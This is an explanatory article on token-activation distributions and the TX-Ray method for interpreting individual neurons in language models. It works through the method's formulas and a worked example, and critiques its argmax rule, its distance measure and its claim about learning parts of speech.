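# Token-activation distributions: summarising which words drive each neuron, and what this shows about learned knowledge

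## Neurons, activations and the inputs that excite them

A token-activation distribution summarises the behaviour of one neuron in a neural network that processes text. It lists the words that activated the neuron across a body of text, with a number for how strongly each did so. Researchers use these summaries to study what a single neuron in a trained language model responds to, and whether that shows what the model has learned. The response is fairly easy to measure, but inferring learned knowledge from it is harder. A neuron may respond to film titles without the network using that response, and a network may store a great deal about films without devoting any single neuron to them.

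*TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2019) uses token-activation distributions to track what a language model gains, keeps and loses during training. It adapts a decade of earlier attempts to interpret single neurons, many of which used images.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Some older models read whole words, and others read single characters. A part-of-speech tag labels a word's grammatical role. In "the capital", "the" is tagged as a determiner and "capital" as a singular noun.

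The model has hidden layers between its input and output, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number in that position when the model reads a given token. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for one dimension of any component's output, so the number of neurons depends on which component is examined. In the base version of BERT, an early transformer, a layer's output has 768 neurons and a single attention head's output has 64.

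Much of the early work concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory along. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write its update as

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $h_t$ is the list of activations, and $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. At each token, the network computes $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ from the current input and the previous activations. The gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i$ sets how much of the new content $g$ to add, and $o$ sets how much of the memory to output. The gates lie between 0 and 1 and tanh lies between -1 and 1, so an LSTM activation lies between -1 and 1 and can be negative. It depends on the current token and everything the network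 has read before it.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses attention layers instead of a running memory to mix information from other tokens into each token's list of numbers. Its feed-forward layers then process each list separately. They multiply it by a learned matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiply by a second learned matrix to return to the original size. In transformer research, "neuron" usually means one of the intermediate numbers in this step.

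Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large quantity of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. After training, a researcher can prune, or ablate, a neuron by removing it or holding its output at a fixed value, and then observe what the network does without it.

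### Searching for strong inputs, and constructing them

The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) considered this method for image networks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and noted that somebody has to choose how many inputs to keep for each neuron and then solve "the problem of how to 'combine' these samples". The aim is to find what the inputs have in common, but often only part of each input produced the activation.

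Their alternative was to construct an input, a technique they named activation maximisation. With the network's weights $\theta$ fixed, one looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $j$, and the constraint fixes the overall size of the input $x$. The procedure starts from random pixels, computes which small change to them would raise the activation, makes that change, rescales the image and repeats until the activation stops rising. On networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same picture for a given neuron. This surprised them, since nothing guarantees that such a function has a single peak. With 20×20 patches the starts no longer agreed.

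Erhan and colleagues also averaged the images that one of their network types generated with a chosen neuron switched on. For digits, the average looked like a digit or two digits laid over each other, but for the 20×20 patches it was not interpretable.

Activation maximisation does not carry over directly to text, because words cannot be adjusted in small steps as a pixel's brightness can. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several workarounds on a network trained on image captions. Optimising word vectors produced vectors unlike those of any real word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. A better method let each position hold a weighted mixture of all words and gradually sharpened the mixture towards a single word. The resulting five-word strings activated their target neurons more strongly than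 the best strings found by searching the corpus.

The strings were hardly English but could be informative. For the output neuron that stands for the word "race", the corpus search returned "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Optimisation returned "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32 (the spelling comes from the model's dictionary). The neuron responded to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, which the single best example from the corpus did not show. This is a reason to record a neuron's activation on many inputs instead of a few extreme ones. Such a record still depends on the corpus, because it can only contain words and combinations that occur there.

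### Single neurons in text

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. One cell started high at the start of each line and decayed until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or within the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger with the depth of indentation. Training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, yet the quotation cell in their example kept its state for about 230.

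Cells like these are hard to summarise by token. A cell that is on throughout a quotation is on for every character in it, so a table of its average activation per character would probably show very little. Its activation depends on the position in the text, and the current character matters mainly when it opens or closes the quotation.

Reading cells by eye also has a selection problem, since the striking ones get into the figures. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a visual tool for examining LSTM states, says that earlier researchers had noticed some interpretable patterns "but also significant noise". Kádár and colleagues (2017) used a somewhat more systematic procedure. As Sajjad and colleagues describe it, Kádár's team extracted the 20 five-word contexts with the highest activation for each neuron and identified the shared concept by hand, which is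 slow and does not scale to a whole network.

The most discussed single neuron of the period is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 neurons on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels, and found the neuron when they fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations. A threshold on that neuron alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons. They inferred that the neuron holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. When they fixed its value at 1 or -1 while the model generated reviews, the reviews were largely positive or negative respectively.

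Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the inference by deleting the neuron and retraining the classifier on the remaining neurons. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review sentences, and fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The comparison favours the sets because they contain 100 times as many neurons, but together with the deletion result it shows that other neurons also carry plenty of sentiment information.

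The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Deletion followed by retraining measures what a classifier can recover from the remaining activations, so it does not contradict the steering result of Radford and colleagues. A neuron can be easy to read and can influence the output without being the place where the knowledge is stored. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports that in later language models, sentiment lies mostly along one direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons and need not match any single neuron.

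Another experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest shows that a network's state at a single position can largely reflect the most recent word. The original classifier used the state after the last character of the text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of the Treebank test sentences cut its accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole sentence started lower, at 88.03%, but scored 89.13% after the same addition.

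### Explaining a decision and probing for a property

Most methods for explaining language models did not look at neurons across a corpus. Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, distinguish "decision-understanding", which concerns one output, from "model-understanding", which concerns the model as a whole. A typical tool for decision-understanding shades the words of a review according to their influence on the model's decision to classify it as negative. This suits a user with one doubtful result, but someone who wants to know what the model has learned in general would have to read and remember a great many shaded reviews. Rethmeier and colleagues give this burden as a main reason for condensing explanations over a corpus. Sajjad and colleagues add that a neuron's behaviour in a particular example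 may not reflect its role over a large corpus.

Probing examines the model in general, but for a property chosen in advance. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher runs a trained model, such as a sentiment classifier, on text in which every word has a part-of-speech tag, and records the activations of one hidden layer. The researcher then trains a second classifier, the probe, to predict the tags from those activations. If the probe does well on new text, the activations contain information about parts of speech. The method is still used on large models. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues in which a linear classifier on layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

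A probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because probes can predict a good deal even from the activations of networks with random weights. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on labels assigned to words at random, which it can only learn by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and it tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones.

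Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where the property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models.

Rethmeier and colleagues object instead that labels are costly and that a probe can only confirm or refute what somebody already expected to find. A list of the words that activate a neuron requires no such expectation, because the reader forms a hypothesis after seeing the list. This is an advantage for exploration, but naming the list is a matter of judgement, and the list is no better evidence than a probe that the network uses what the neuron responds to. The method also treats neurons one at a time. Sajjad and colleagues consider this a general limitation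 of corpus-based methods, which miss knowledge that is spread across a group of neurons, as sentiment seems to be.

### Why words can be averaged and pictures cannot

Vision researchers had meanwhile found a way to summarise many inputs at once. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and kept the activations at one random location in each. They arranged these million lists of numbers on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. They then used an optimisation procedure related to activation maximisation to produce a picture for each average. The atlas averages activations rather than photographs, which would have blurred into grey much as the superposed digits did.

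In the atlas, one detector appeared to respond both to the red stitching on baseballs and to the teeth and pink mouths of sharks, and pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the classification to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time. But the atlas depends on which images go into it, and atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. Carter and colleagues give this as a reason the technique was not yet much help to people developing models.

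Activations are easier to combine for text than for images because tokens repeat exactly. Two photographs of a horse share almost no pixel values, so there is no natural heading under which to group their activations, whereas the token "horse" is the same each time it occurs. If a neuron's activation is 0.6 at one occurrence and 0.2 at another, its mean activation for "horse" over the two is 0.4. Repeating this calculation for every token in the corpus turns thousands of separate readings into one list, without averaging the inputs themselves. A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, can then show up as a mixed list, whereas a single best example would show only one of those things.

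The shared vocabulary also makes lists comparable. A neuron's means for "horse" before and after fine-tuning refer to the same token, so one can subtract them, or measure the distance between the two full lists. But averaging discards context. The mean does not show whether the 0.6 came from a sentence about racing and the 0.2 from one about farming.

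## How TX-Ray turns a neuron into a distribution over tokens (2019)

Each time the network reads a token, TX-Ray keeps only the highest activation in the layer and records which neuron produced it. Under this argmax rule, that neuron "wins" the token. TX-Ray then averages the activations it kept by token. Rethmeier and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in December 2019 and published it in August 2020 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

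The TX-Ray paper presents its method as a version of activation maximisation for text. Erhan and colleagues fixed a neuron and looked for the input that activates it most, so every neuron had a best input. TX-Ray instead fixes the input and looks for the most active neuron, so every token in the corpus goes to exactly one neuron, and some neurons may get none.

### From a corpus to one distribution per neuron

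The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the trained network over the corpus without changing its weights, and take the activations of one hidden layer at every token.
2. For each token occurrence, write one row containing the token, the neuron with the highest activation, and the value of that activation.
3. For each neuron, collect the rows it won, group them by token, and average the activations in each group.
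4. Divide the neuron's averages by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, let $a_{t,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $t$ of the corpus, and let $S_n(f)$ be the set of positions where the token is $f$ and neuron $n$ has the highest activation. The neuron's average for $f$, and the share of its distribution that $f$ receives, are

$$\mu_n(f) = \frac{1}{|S_n(f)|}\sum_{t \in S_n(f)} a_{t,n}, \qquad p_n(f) = \frac{\mu_n(f)}{\sum_g \mu_n(g)}$$

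where $g$ runs over all the tokens that the neuron has won at least once. Rethmeier and colleagues call $p_n(f)$ an "activation probability", which is a little misleading. It is neither the probability that the neuron activates on $f$ nor the probability that its next win will be $f$. It is the share of $f$ in the sum of the neuron's averages.

TX-Ray averages a neuron's activations for a token over only the occurrences where that neuron has the highest activation. If a neuron has activations of 0.6 and 0.2 for two occurrences of "horse" but is the highest only at the first, TX-Ray records 0.6 instead of the mean, 0.4. A neuron that is the highest at one in a thousand occurrences of "horse" can therefore have the same average as a neuron that is the highest at all of them.

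Rethmeier and colleagues add a part-of-speech tag from an automatic tagger to the three entries in each row. If the network is a classifier, they also add its predicted probability and the correct label. The talk slides *Learning, evaluating and explaining (XAI) transferable text representations* (Rethmeier, Augenstein and Saxena, 2020) group words by part of speech because a plot by word would need about 100,000 positions on its horizontal axis. The bars for parts of speech add up to 1, but the individual words appear at their plain average activation, so a word's height is not its share of the distribution.

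A toy example in the slides shows how to read the output. One neuron activates more strongly than any other on "cake" and "cookies", and another does so on "I" and "than". This suggests that the first neuron responds to sweets and the second to very common words.

### A worked example

*Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Saxena, 2020), a master's thesis by one of TX-Ray's developers, illustrates the argmax rule with a seven-neuron network that reads the sentence "What is your name ?". The highest activation for each token is in bold.

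| Neuron | "What" | "is" | "your" | "name" | "?" | Sum of winning activations | Sum of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | -0.452 | **0.985** | -0.147 | **0.777** | 1.762 | 1.288 |
| 2 | 0.589 | **0.785** | 0.111 | 0.146 | -0.438 | 0.785 | 1.193 |
| 3 | -0.268 | 0.356 | 0.365 | 0.658 | -0.999 | 0 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.752 | -0.215 | -0.753 | 0.356 | 0.426 | 0 | 0.566 |
| 5 | **0.999** | 0.652 | 0.159 | 0.741 | 0.476 | 0.999 | 3.027 |
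| 6 | -0.856 | 0.325 | 0.789 | **0.856** | -0.624 | 0.856 | 0.490 |
| 7 | 0.523 | -0.999 | 0.963 | 0.321 | 0.612 | 0 | 1.420 |

Neuron 1 has the highest activation of any neuron on "your" (0.985) and "?" (0.777). Each token occurs once, so these values are also the averages. Dividing them by their sum, 1.762, gives a distribution of 0.559 for "your" and 0.441 for "?".

Neurons 2, 5 and 6 each have the highest activation for only one token, so each neuron's distribution gives that token a share of 1. The scaling has removed the strength of the response. Neuron 2 would have the same distribution if its activation for "is" were 0.95 instead of 0.785, or even 0.66, which is still just above neuron 5's activation.

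Neurons 3, 4 and 7 do not have the highest activation for any token, so they have no distribution. Saxena calls such neurons "dead" and describes them as never activated, or deactivated by further training. That description does not fit neuron 7. Its activation is always at least 0.321 away from zero, and for "your" it falls only 0.022 short of neuron 1's. By summed activation, neuron 7 is the second most active of the seven, behind neuron 5. "Empty" is a better word than "dead" because it describes the neuron's token list, not its activity.

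Neuron 5 has the opposite problem, because its distribution makes the network's least selective neuron look like a specialist in one word. It is the only neuron with a positive activation on all five tokens, it has the second-highest activation on "is" and "name", and its activations have by far the largest sum. But its TX-Ray distribution contains only "What".

The thesis's text also doesn't match its table. Saxena writes that the winner is the most activated neuron "in magnitude", which would normally mean ignoring the sign. The table instead uses the largest signed value, as does the formula in the original paper. If the winner were chosen by magnitude, neuron 7 would win "is" and neuron 3 would win "?", both with activations of -0.999. Neuron 2 would then be empty, and neuron 1 would keep only "your". Ignoring the minus sign would therefore change the status of three of the seven neurons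 in this small example.

### Length and distance

Neuron length is the number of different tokens in a neuron's distribution. In the example, neuron 1 has length 2, neuron 5 has length 1 and neuron 7 has length 0. In the notes to their code, Rethmeier and colleagues interpret a neuron that becomes shorter during training as specialising, and one that becomes longer as responding more generally. But a neuron can also be short simply because other neurons had slightly higher activations, as with neuron 5. Length also depends on the corpus, because more text can only add tokens to a distribution.

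To measure how much a neuron has changed, they compute the Hellinger distance between its distribution $p$ before a training step and its distribution $q$ after it:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_f \left(\sqrt{p(f)} - \sqrt{q(f)}\right)^2} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_f \sqrt{p(f)\,q(f)}}$$

The sum covers every token that occurs in either distribution, with a token counted as 0 where it is missing. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The code notes use "Hellinger length" for the number of distinct tokens across both distributions. For example, a neuron with "I" and "like" before, and "I" and "cookies" after, has a Hellinger length of 3.

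Suppose neuron 1 wins only "your" after further training. Its distribution changes from (0.559, 0.441) to (1, 0), so the sum in the second form of the formula is $\sqrt{0.559} \approx 0.748$, and the distance is $\sqrt{1 - 0.748} \approx 0.50$. If it won only "?" instead, the distance would be about 0.58, because "?" started with the smaller share.

Rethmeier and colleagues warn that distances are not comparable between neurons with different numbers of tokens in their lists. If all of a neuron's tokens have equal shares and one is replaced with a new token, the distance is 0.1 for a list of 100 tokens, 0.71 for two tokens, and 1 for one token. A high distance for a neuron with a short list may therefore reflect a single word, and such neurons can easily reach the top when one ranks neurons by distance to find interesting ones.

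The comparison also assumes that neurons with the same index correspond before and after fine-tuning. This is reasonable if fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, since neuron 7 after fine-tuning is an altered version of neuron 7 before. Neurons in two networks that started from different random weights don't correspond in this way, so the distance between their seventh neurons would mean very little.

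### Why Hellinger distance is not a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence

Rethmeier and colleagues chose Hellinger distance because it is symmetric, meaning that it does not matter which distribution comes first. But they also describe it as "a symmetric version of the Kullback Leibler divergence", and repeat the remark in the talk slides. This is a mistake. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is another common measure of the difference between two distributions:

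$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_f p(f)\log\frac{p(f)}{q(f)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence generally changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. Averaging the two directions makes it symmetric and gives Jeffreys' divergence, as *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound* (2014) defines it. Another symmetric option is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on evaluating AI in physics, describes it as the symmetrised and smoothed variant and defines Hellinger distance separately. Taneja, in *Refinement Inequalities Among Symmetric Divergence Measures*, notes that the Jeffreys and Jensen-Shannon measures use logarithms but Hellinger's does not.

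The mistake does not affect the TX-Ray results, because the paper gives the correct formula for Hellinger distance. It would matter to somebody who took the remark literally and used a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence (Jeffreys' divergence) instead. When neuron 1 loses "?", that token's share falls from 0.441 to 0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from "before" to "after" then involves dividing by zero and is infinite, so Jeffreys' divergence is infinite too. Tokens often drop in and out of these lists, so this would happen for many neurons.

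The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not have this problem. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (2019) notes that it always has an upper bound, unlike Jeffreys' divergence. It would also have worked for TX-Ray, but with different values. For neuron 1, it is about 0.18 with natural logarithms, compared with a Hellinger distance of 0.50.

### Empty, shared and gained neurons

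Hellinger distance needs two distributions, and an empty neuron has none, so Rethmeier and colleagues treat the distance as undefined. Replacing the missing distribution with zeros would not help, because the formula would then give $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, whatever the other distribution was.

TX-Ray therefore also classifies neurons by state. A shared neuron has a non-empty distribution both before and after the training step, a gained neuron has one only after it, and an avoided neuron has one only before it.

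The distances cover only the shared neurons, so their average leaves out every neuron that lost its whole list or gained one. These are arguably the largest changes. Judging how much a network has changed therefore requires both the average distance and the number of neurons that kept, lost or gained a list.

The definitions do not require gained neurons to have become more active or avoided ones less active, although Rethmeier and colleagues describe them that way. In Saxena's table, suppose that further training lowers neuron 1's activation for "your" from 0.985 to 0.960 and changes nothing else. Neuron 7, still at 0.963, now wins "your" and counts as gained, although none of its own activations has changed. Neuron 1 keeps only "?", at a distance of 0.58 from its earlier distribution, which looks like a major change even though only one of its activations fell, by 0.025.

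The distributions are less fragile on a real corpus than on five tokens, because a neuron with hundreds of wins will not lose them all to one small shift. Neurons with only a few wins could still lose them all this way.

### What the argmax rule discards

Rethmeier and colleagues kept only the highest activation for each token because this takes less computation and makes the result easier to read. In their pretraining experiment, an LSTM with 1,500 neurons processes 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which produces 600 million activations. The argmax rule keeps 400,000 of them, or one in 1,500.

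The first TX-Ray preprint acknowledges that the rule is a strong assumption for an LSTM. An LSTM language model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of all its activations, so training does not specifically encourage it to concentrate the response to a token in one neuron. Activations also cannot exceed 1, and when several neurons come close to that limit at the same token, a difference in the third decimal place can determine which of them is credited with the token.

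TX-Ray discards, among other information, the activations of runner-up neurons. If two neurons respond almost identically to film titles but one always has a slightly higher activation, TX-Ray shows that one as a neuron for film titles and the other as empty. Rethmeier and colleagues used pruning to test the separate question of whether the network could do without such empty neurons.

The argmax rule also discards strong negative activations. An activation of -0.999 can influence the output as much as one of 0.999, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight that can itself be negative. A neuron like the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues could be assigned words only at the positive end of its range, although the negative end was half of what made it interesting.

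The argmax rule does solve a problem that the paper does not discuss. A probability distribution cannot contain negative shares, and Hellinger distance takes the square root of each share. If all activations were included, neuron 7's share for "is" would be -0.999 divided by 1.420, or about -0.70, which has no real square root. The highest of 1,500 activations is very unlikely to be negative, so the argmax rule almost always avoids this. The published code can also collect all activations, and Saxena sums them in some of the thesis's pruning experiments, but anyone turning them into distributions has to decide how to handle the signs, for instance by building separate distributions for the positive and negative values.

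### What averaging by token discards

Averaging also discards other information, most obviously frequency, and would do so even without the argmax rule. Suppose a neuron is the most active neuron for "the" 10,000 times, with an average activation of 0.8, and for "zeppelin" once, also at 0.8. Each word gets a share of 0.5. If the neuron is never the most active one for "zeppelin" in the next run, perhaps because the new corpus does not contain the word, the distance between the two distributions is 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though "zeppelin" accounted for only one of the 10,001 occurrences.

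Averaging has an advantage over summing. Summing a neuron's activations for each word, to get its activation mass, would give "the" 8,000 and "zeppelin" 0.8. Common words would then dominate nearly every list, and the lists would largely reflect the corpus's word counts. Averages come closer to what the neuron responds to, but an average over one occurrence counts as much as an average over thousands, even though it is less reliable. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences per token would be a simple remedy.

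The averages may also carry less information than they seem to. If a neuron's winning activations are all of similar size, its tokens get nearly equal shares, and the distribution is little more than a list of words. The Hellinger distance between two such distributions then depends almost entirely on how many words they have in common. For two lists of 100 words with 50 in common, it is about 0.71.

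The distance also ignores similarity of meaning. A neuron that moves from "film" to "movie", or even to "films", has a distance of 1, the same as one that moves from "film" to "with". This matters for the comparisons TX-Ray was built for, because two corpora can use different words for the same things. A neuron that responds to the same subject in both would then seem to have changed completely.

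Part-of-speech tags partly fix this, but they are coarse. A distribution over tags would show no change between "film" and "movie", but it would also show none between "film" and "leadership", because all three are singular nouns.

Losing context is probably the most serious loss for an LSTM, because TX-Ray attributes the whole activation to the current token. The list for Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell would contain whatever words happened to occur in quotations when the cell's activation was highest, and it might look like noise.

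Saxena makes the related criticism that the highest activation shows the effect of a single token on a neuron but misses the effect of the whole sequence. Rethmeier and colleagues mention that the same calculation works for sequences of several words, which could be traced through more than one layer, but they used single words and one layer to keep the presentation concise. Short sequences would capture some context, such as the difference between "not good" and "very good", but not a quotation that began 200 characters earlier. They would also make the lists much longer, and most entries would be based on one or two occurrences.

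## What the distributions showed from pretraining to fine-tuning (2019 to 2020)

Rethmeier and colleagues tried the method on one small network at successive points in its training. They pretrained a one-layer LSTM with 1,500 neurons to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million words. Pretraining lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the text. They then ran the network on IMDB film reviews without changing its weights, before fine-tuning it to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

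A neuron's distribution can differ between two of these points because the weights changed or because the text changed, so it helps to track which changed.

| Comparison | Weights | Text | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 1 and 48 of pretraining | Different | Same | 544 |
| Epochs 48 and 49 of pretraining | Slightly different | Same | 1,335 |
| Wikipedia and film reviews | Same | Different | 1,323 |
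| Film reviews before and after fine-tuning | Different | Same | 675 |

### Pretraining

Early in pretraining, the most active neuron for each token always came from a minority of the neurons, so only those neurons had distributions. Only 544 neurons had a distribution at both epoch 1 and epoch 48, while 1,335 had one at both epoch 48 and epoch 49. At least 791 neurons therefore had no distribution at epoch 1 but had one at epoch 48.

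The distributions had also settled by the end. Hellinger distances were 99.92% smaller between epochs 48 and 49 than between epochs 1 and 48. Some drop is expected, because the later comparison spans one epoch and the earlier one spans 47. But if the distributions had changed at a steady rate, a single epoch would have accounted for at least 2% of the earlier distance, and the actual figure is 0.08%. This slowdown need not mean that the network had nothing left to learn. Training programs commonly make smaller weight updates as progress slows, which alone would make the distributions more stable.

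Mean neuron length fell from 944.76 tokens to about 520, but this drop is harder to interpret because the two averages cover different sets of neurons. Every token occurrence has exactly one winning neuron, so when more neurons win, each wins fewer tokens on average. Their token lists then tend to become shorter even if no neuron has become more selective, although the notes to the code by Rethmeier and colleagues describe shortening as a sign of specialisation.

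If each average covers the shared neurons in its comparison, the rise from 544 to 1,335 neurons cuts the average number of wins per neuron by 59%. Mean list length fell by only 45%. A list should shrink less than the number of wins because many wins repeat a word already on the list, so redistributing wins across more neurons could explain the whole drop in length. Testing for specialisation would require comparing the list lengths of the same 544 neurons at epochs 1 and 48.

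Multiplying each average by its number of neurons gives about 514,000 list entries at first and 694,000 later. On this reading, a typical word was on more neurons' lists at the end of pretraining than at the start, which is not what one would expect if each neuron were taking over a smaller vocabulary of its own. (Both totals are larger than the 400,000 tokens in the paper's calculation of how many activations the argmax rule keeps, so the lengths presumably come from a longer text.)

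### The same network on film reviews

In the pretrained network, 1,323 neurons had a token-activation distribution on both Wikipedia and film reviews. That is nearly all of the neurons that had one on Wikipedia at the end of pretraining, if that total was close to 1,335.

Sharing is a weak condition, though, because a neuron counts as shared if it wins one token in each corpus, even if the tokens differ. The distances are more informative because a small distance means that the neuron won much the same words in the reviews as in the encyclopedia. Rethmeier and colleagues describe such continuity as the transfer of learned abstractions to a new domain, but it does not show that the neuron's response is useful for understanding reviews.

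The weights did not change in this comparison, so learning cannot explain a large distance. The distance can be large because the reviews contain different words, or because the same words occur in different contexts and activate a different neuron most strongly. Restricting both distributions to words found in both corpora would remove the first cause. Comparing two halves of Wikipedia would show how large the distances are when the subject matter hardly changes.

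The paper looks more closely at neurons 637 and 1360 for this step. They illustrate what a distance looks like, but two neurons out of 1,323 are too few to show what is typical. Rethmeier and colleagues' code has functions for plotting the ten neurons with the largest distances and the ten with the smallest. This is a sensible way to find interesting cases, but it doesn't give a representative sample.

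### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the number of winning neurons. Of the 1,500 neurons, 675 had a distribution both before and after fine-tuning, 85 gained one, and 740 had none afterwards. That left 760 neurons with a distribution, compared with at least 1,323 on film reviews before fine-tuning. Between 648 and 740 neurons must therefore have lost theirs. The average distance covers only the 675 shared neurons, so it leaves out roughly as many neurons as it includes.

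A natural explanation is that sorting reviews into two classes requires much less than predicting the next word, so the responses that helped with the new task may have remained while the others faded. The argmax rule could also produce the same count if fine-tuning created a neuron that stayed close to 1 throughout every positive review, much as the sentiment neuron in the Amazon model tracked a review's tone. The rule would assign most of the tokens in those reviews to that neuron, whatever they were. Its list would be long and full of ordinary words, and many other neurons would become empty even if their own activations had not changed.

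At most 740 neurons stopped responding, because some of the neurons with empty distributions may still have responded without being the most active for any token. Recording all activations would distinguish these from the neurons that stopped. Rethmeier and colleagues instead used the distributions to guide pruning, and found that this could improve accuracy on new reviews.

They also discuss neurons 47, 877, 372 and 688 individually. Saxena reproduces the plot of neuron 877 and captions it as a demonstration of knowledge transfer from the pretrained network to the fine-tuned one, but the 2020 paper does not describe it that way. Readers could disagree about such a plot because the paper does not say how much overlap a shared neuron needs before it counts as a case of transfer. If a neuron keeps ten words from its old list and adds fifty new ones, one reader can point to the ten as transferred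 knowledge while another points to the fifty as new learning.

### Parts of speech after one epoch

The most general finding in the paper's abstract is that early pretraining automatically learns "linguistic abstractions like parts-of-speech". To test this, Rethmeier and colleagues added up the winning activations on words with each part-of-speech tag and calculated each tag's percentage of the total activation mass. After the first epoch, these percentages already resembled the tags' frequencies in WikiText-2, which they took as a sign that the network had learned parts of speech.

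There is a problem with this inference. The objection that follows is a deduction from how the method works, not a published result. Each token occurrence contributes exactly one winning activation. If $N_k$ is the number of occurrences with tag $k$, and $\bar a_k$ is the mean winning activation on them, the tag's share of the mass is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{N_k\,\bar a_k}{\sum_j N_j\,\bar a_j}$$

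If the means $\bar a_k$ are similar for all tags, they cancel, and the share is the tag's frequency in the corpus. This can happen even if the network does not distinguish nouns from verbs, as long as the strongest of its 1,500 neurons is about equally strong on both.

A hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens has 300 nouns, 100 determiners and 600 other words, with mean winning activations of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.88. Multiplying each count by its mean gives activation masses of 270, 85 and 528, or 30.6%, 9.6% and 59.8% of the total. These shares are very close to the word frequencies of 30%, 10% and 60%, even though the example doesn't assume that any neuron responds to a particular part of speech.

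If we randomly shuffle the tags among the tokens, every tag keeps its count, but all three means move towards the overall average of about 0.88. The match with the frequencies is then closer than it was with the correct tags, so this match cannot be evidence that the network has learned the correct tags.

An LSTM with random weights would probably pass the test too, since it also has a highest activation at every token. Its activations may be smaller overall, but the common factor cancels from the formula. Rethmeier and colleagues compare the first epoch with later ones but not with the network before training, so we cannot rule this out from their results.

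The repository's notes support this account of the calculation. They describe a function that compares each tag's frequency with its percentage of activation mass, early and late in pretraining. They differ from the paper in listing IMDB, not WikiText-2, as the source of the frequencies. If the objection is right, the percentages should follow the tag frequencies of the text used to record the activations, even if the network was trained on a different text.

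Better evidence would come from testing whether an individual neuron's wins fall on a single part of speech more often than they would in an untrained network. Even then, word identity could explain much of the result. A neuron that wins only "the" would count as a determiner neuron whether or not the network treats "the" and "a" as members of the same class.

### Another route to the same conclusion

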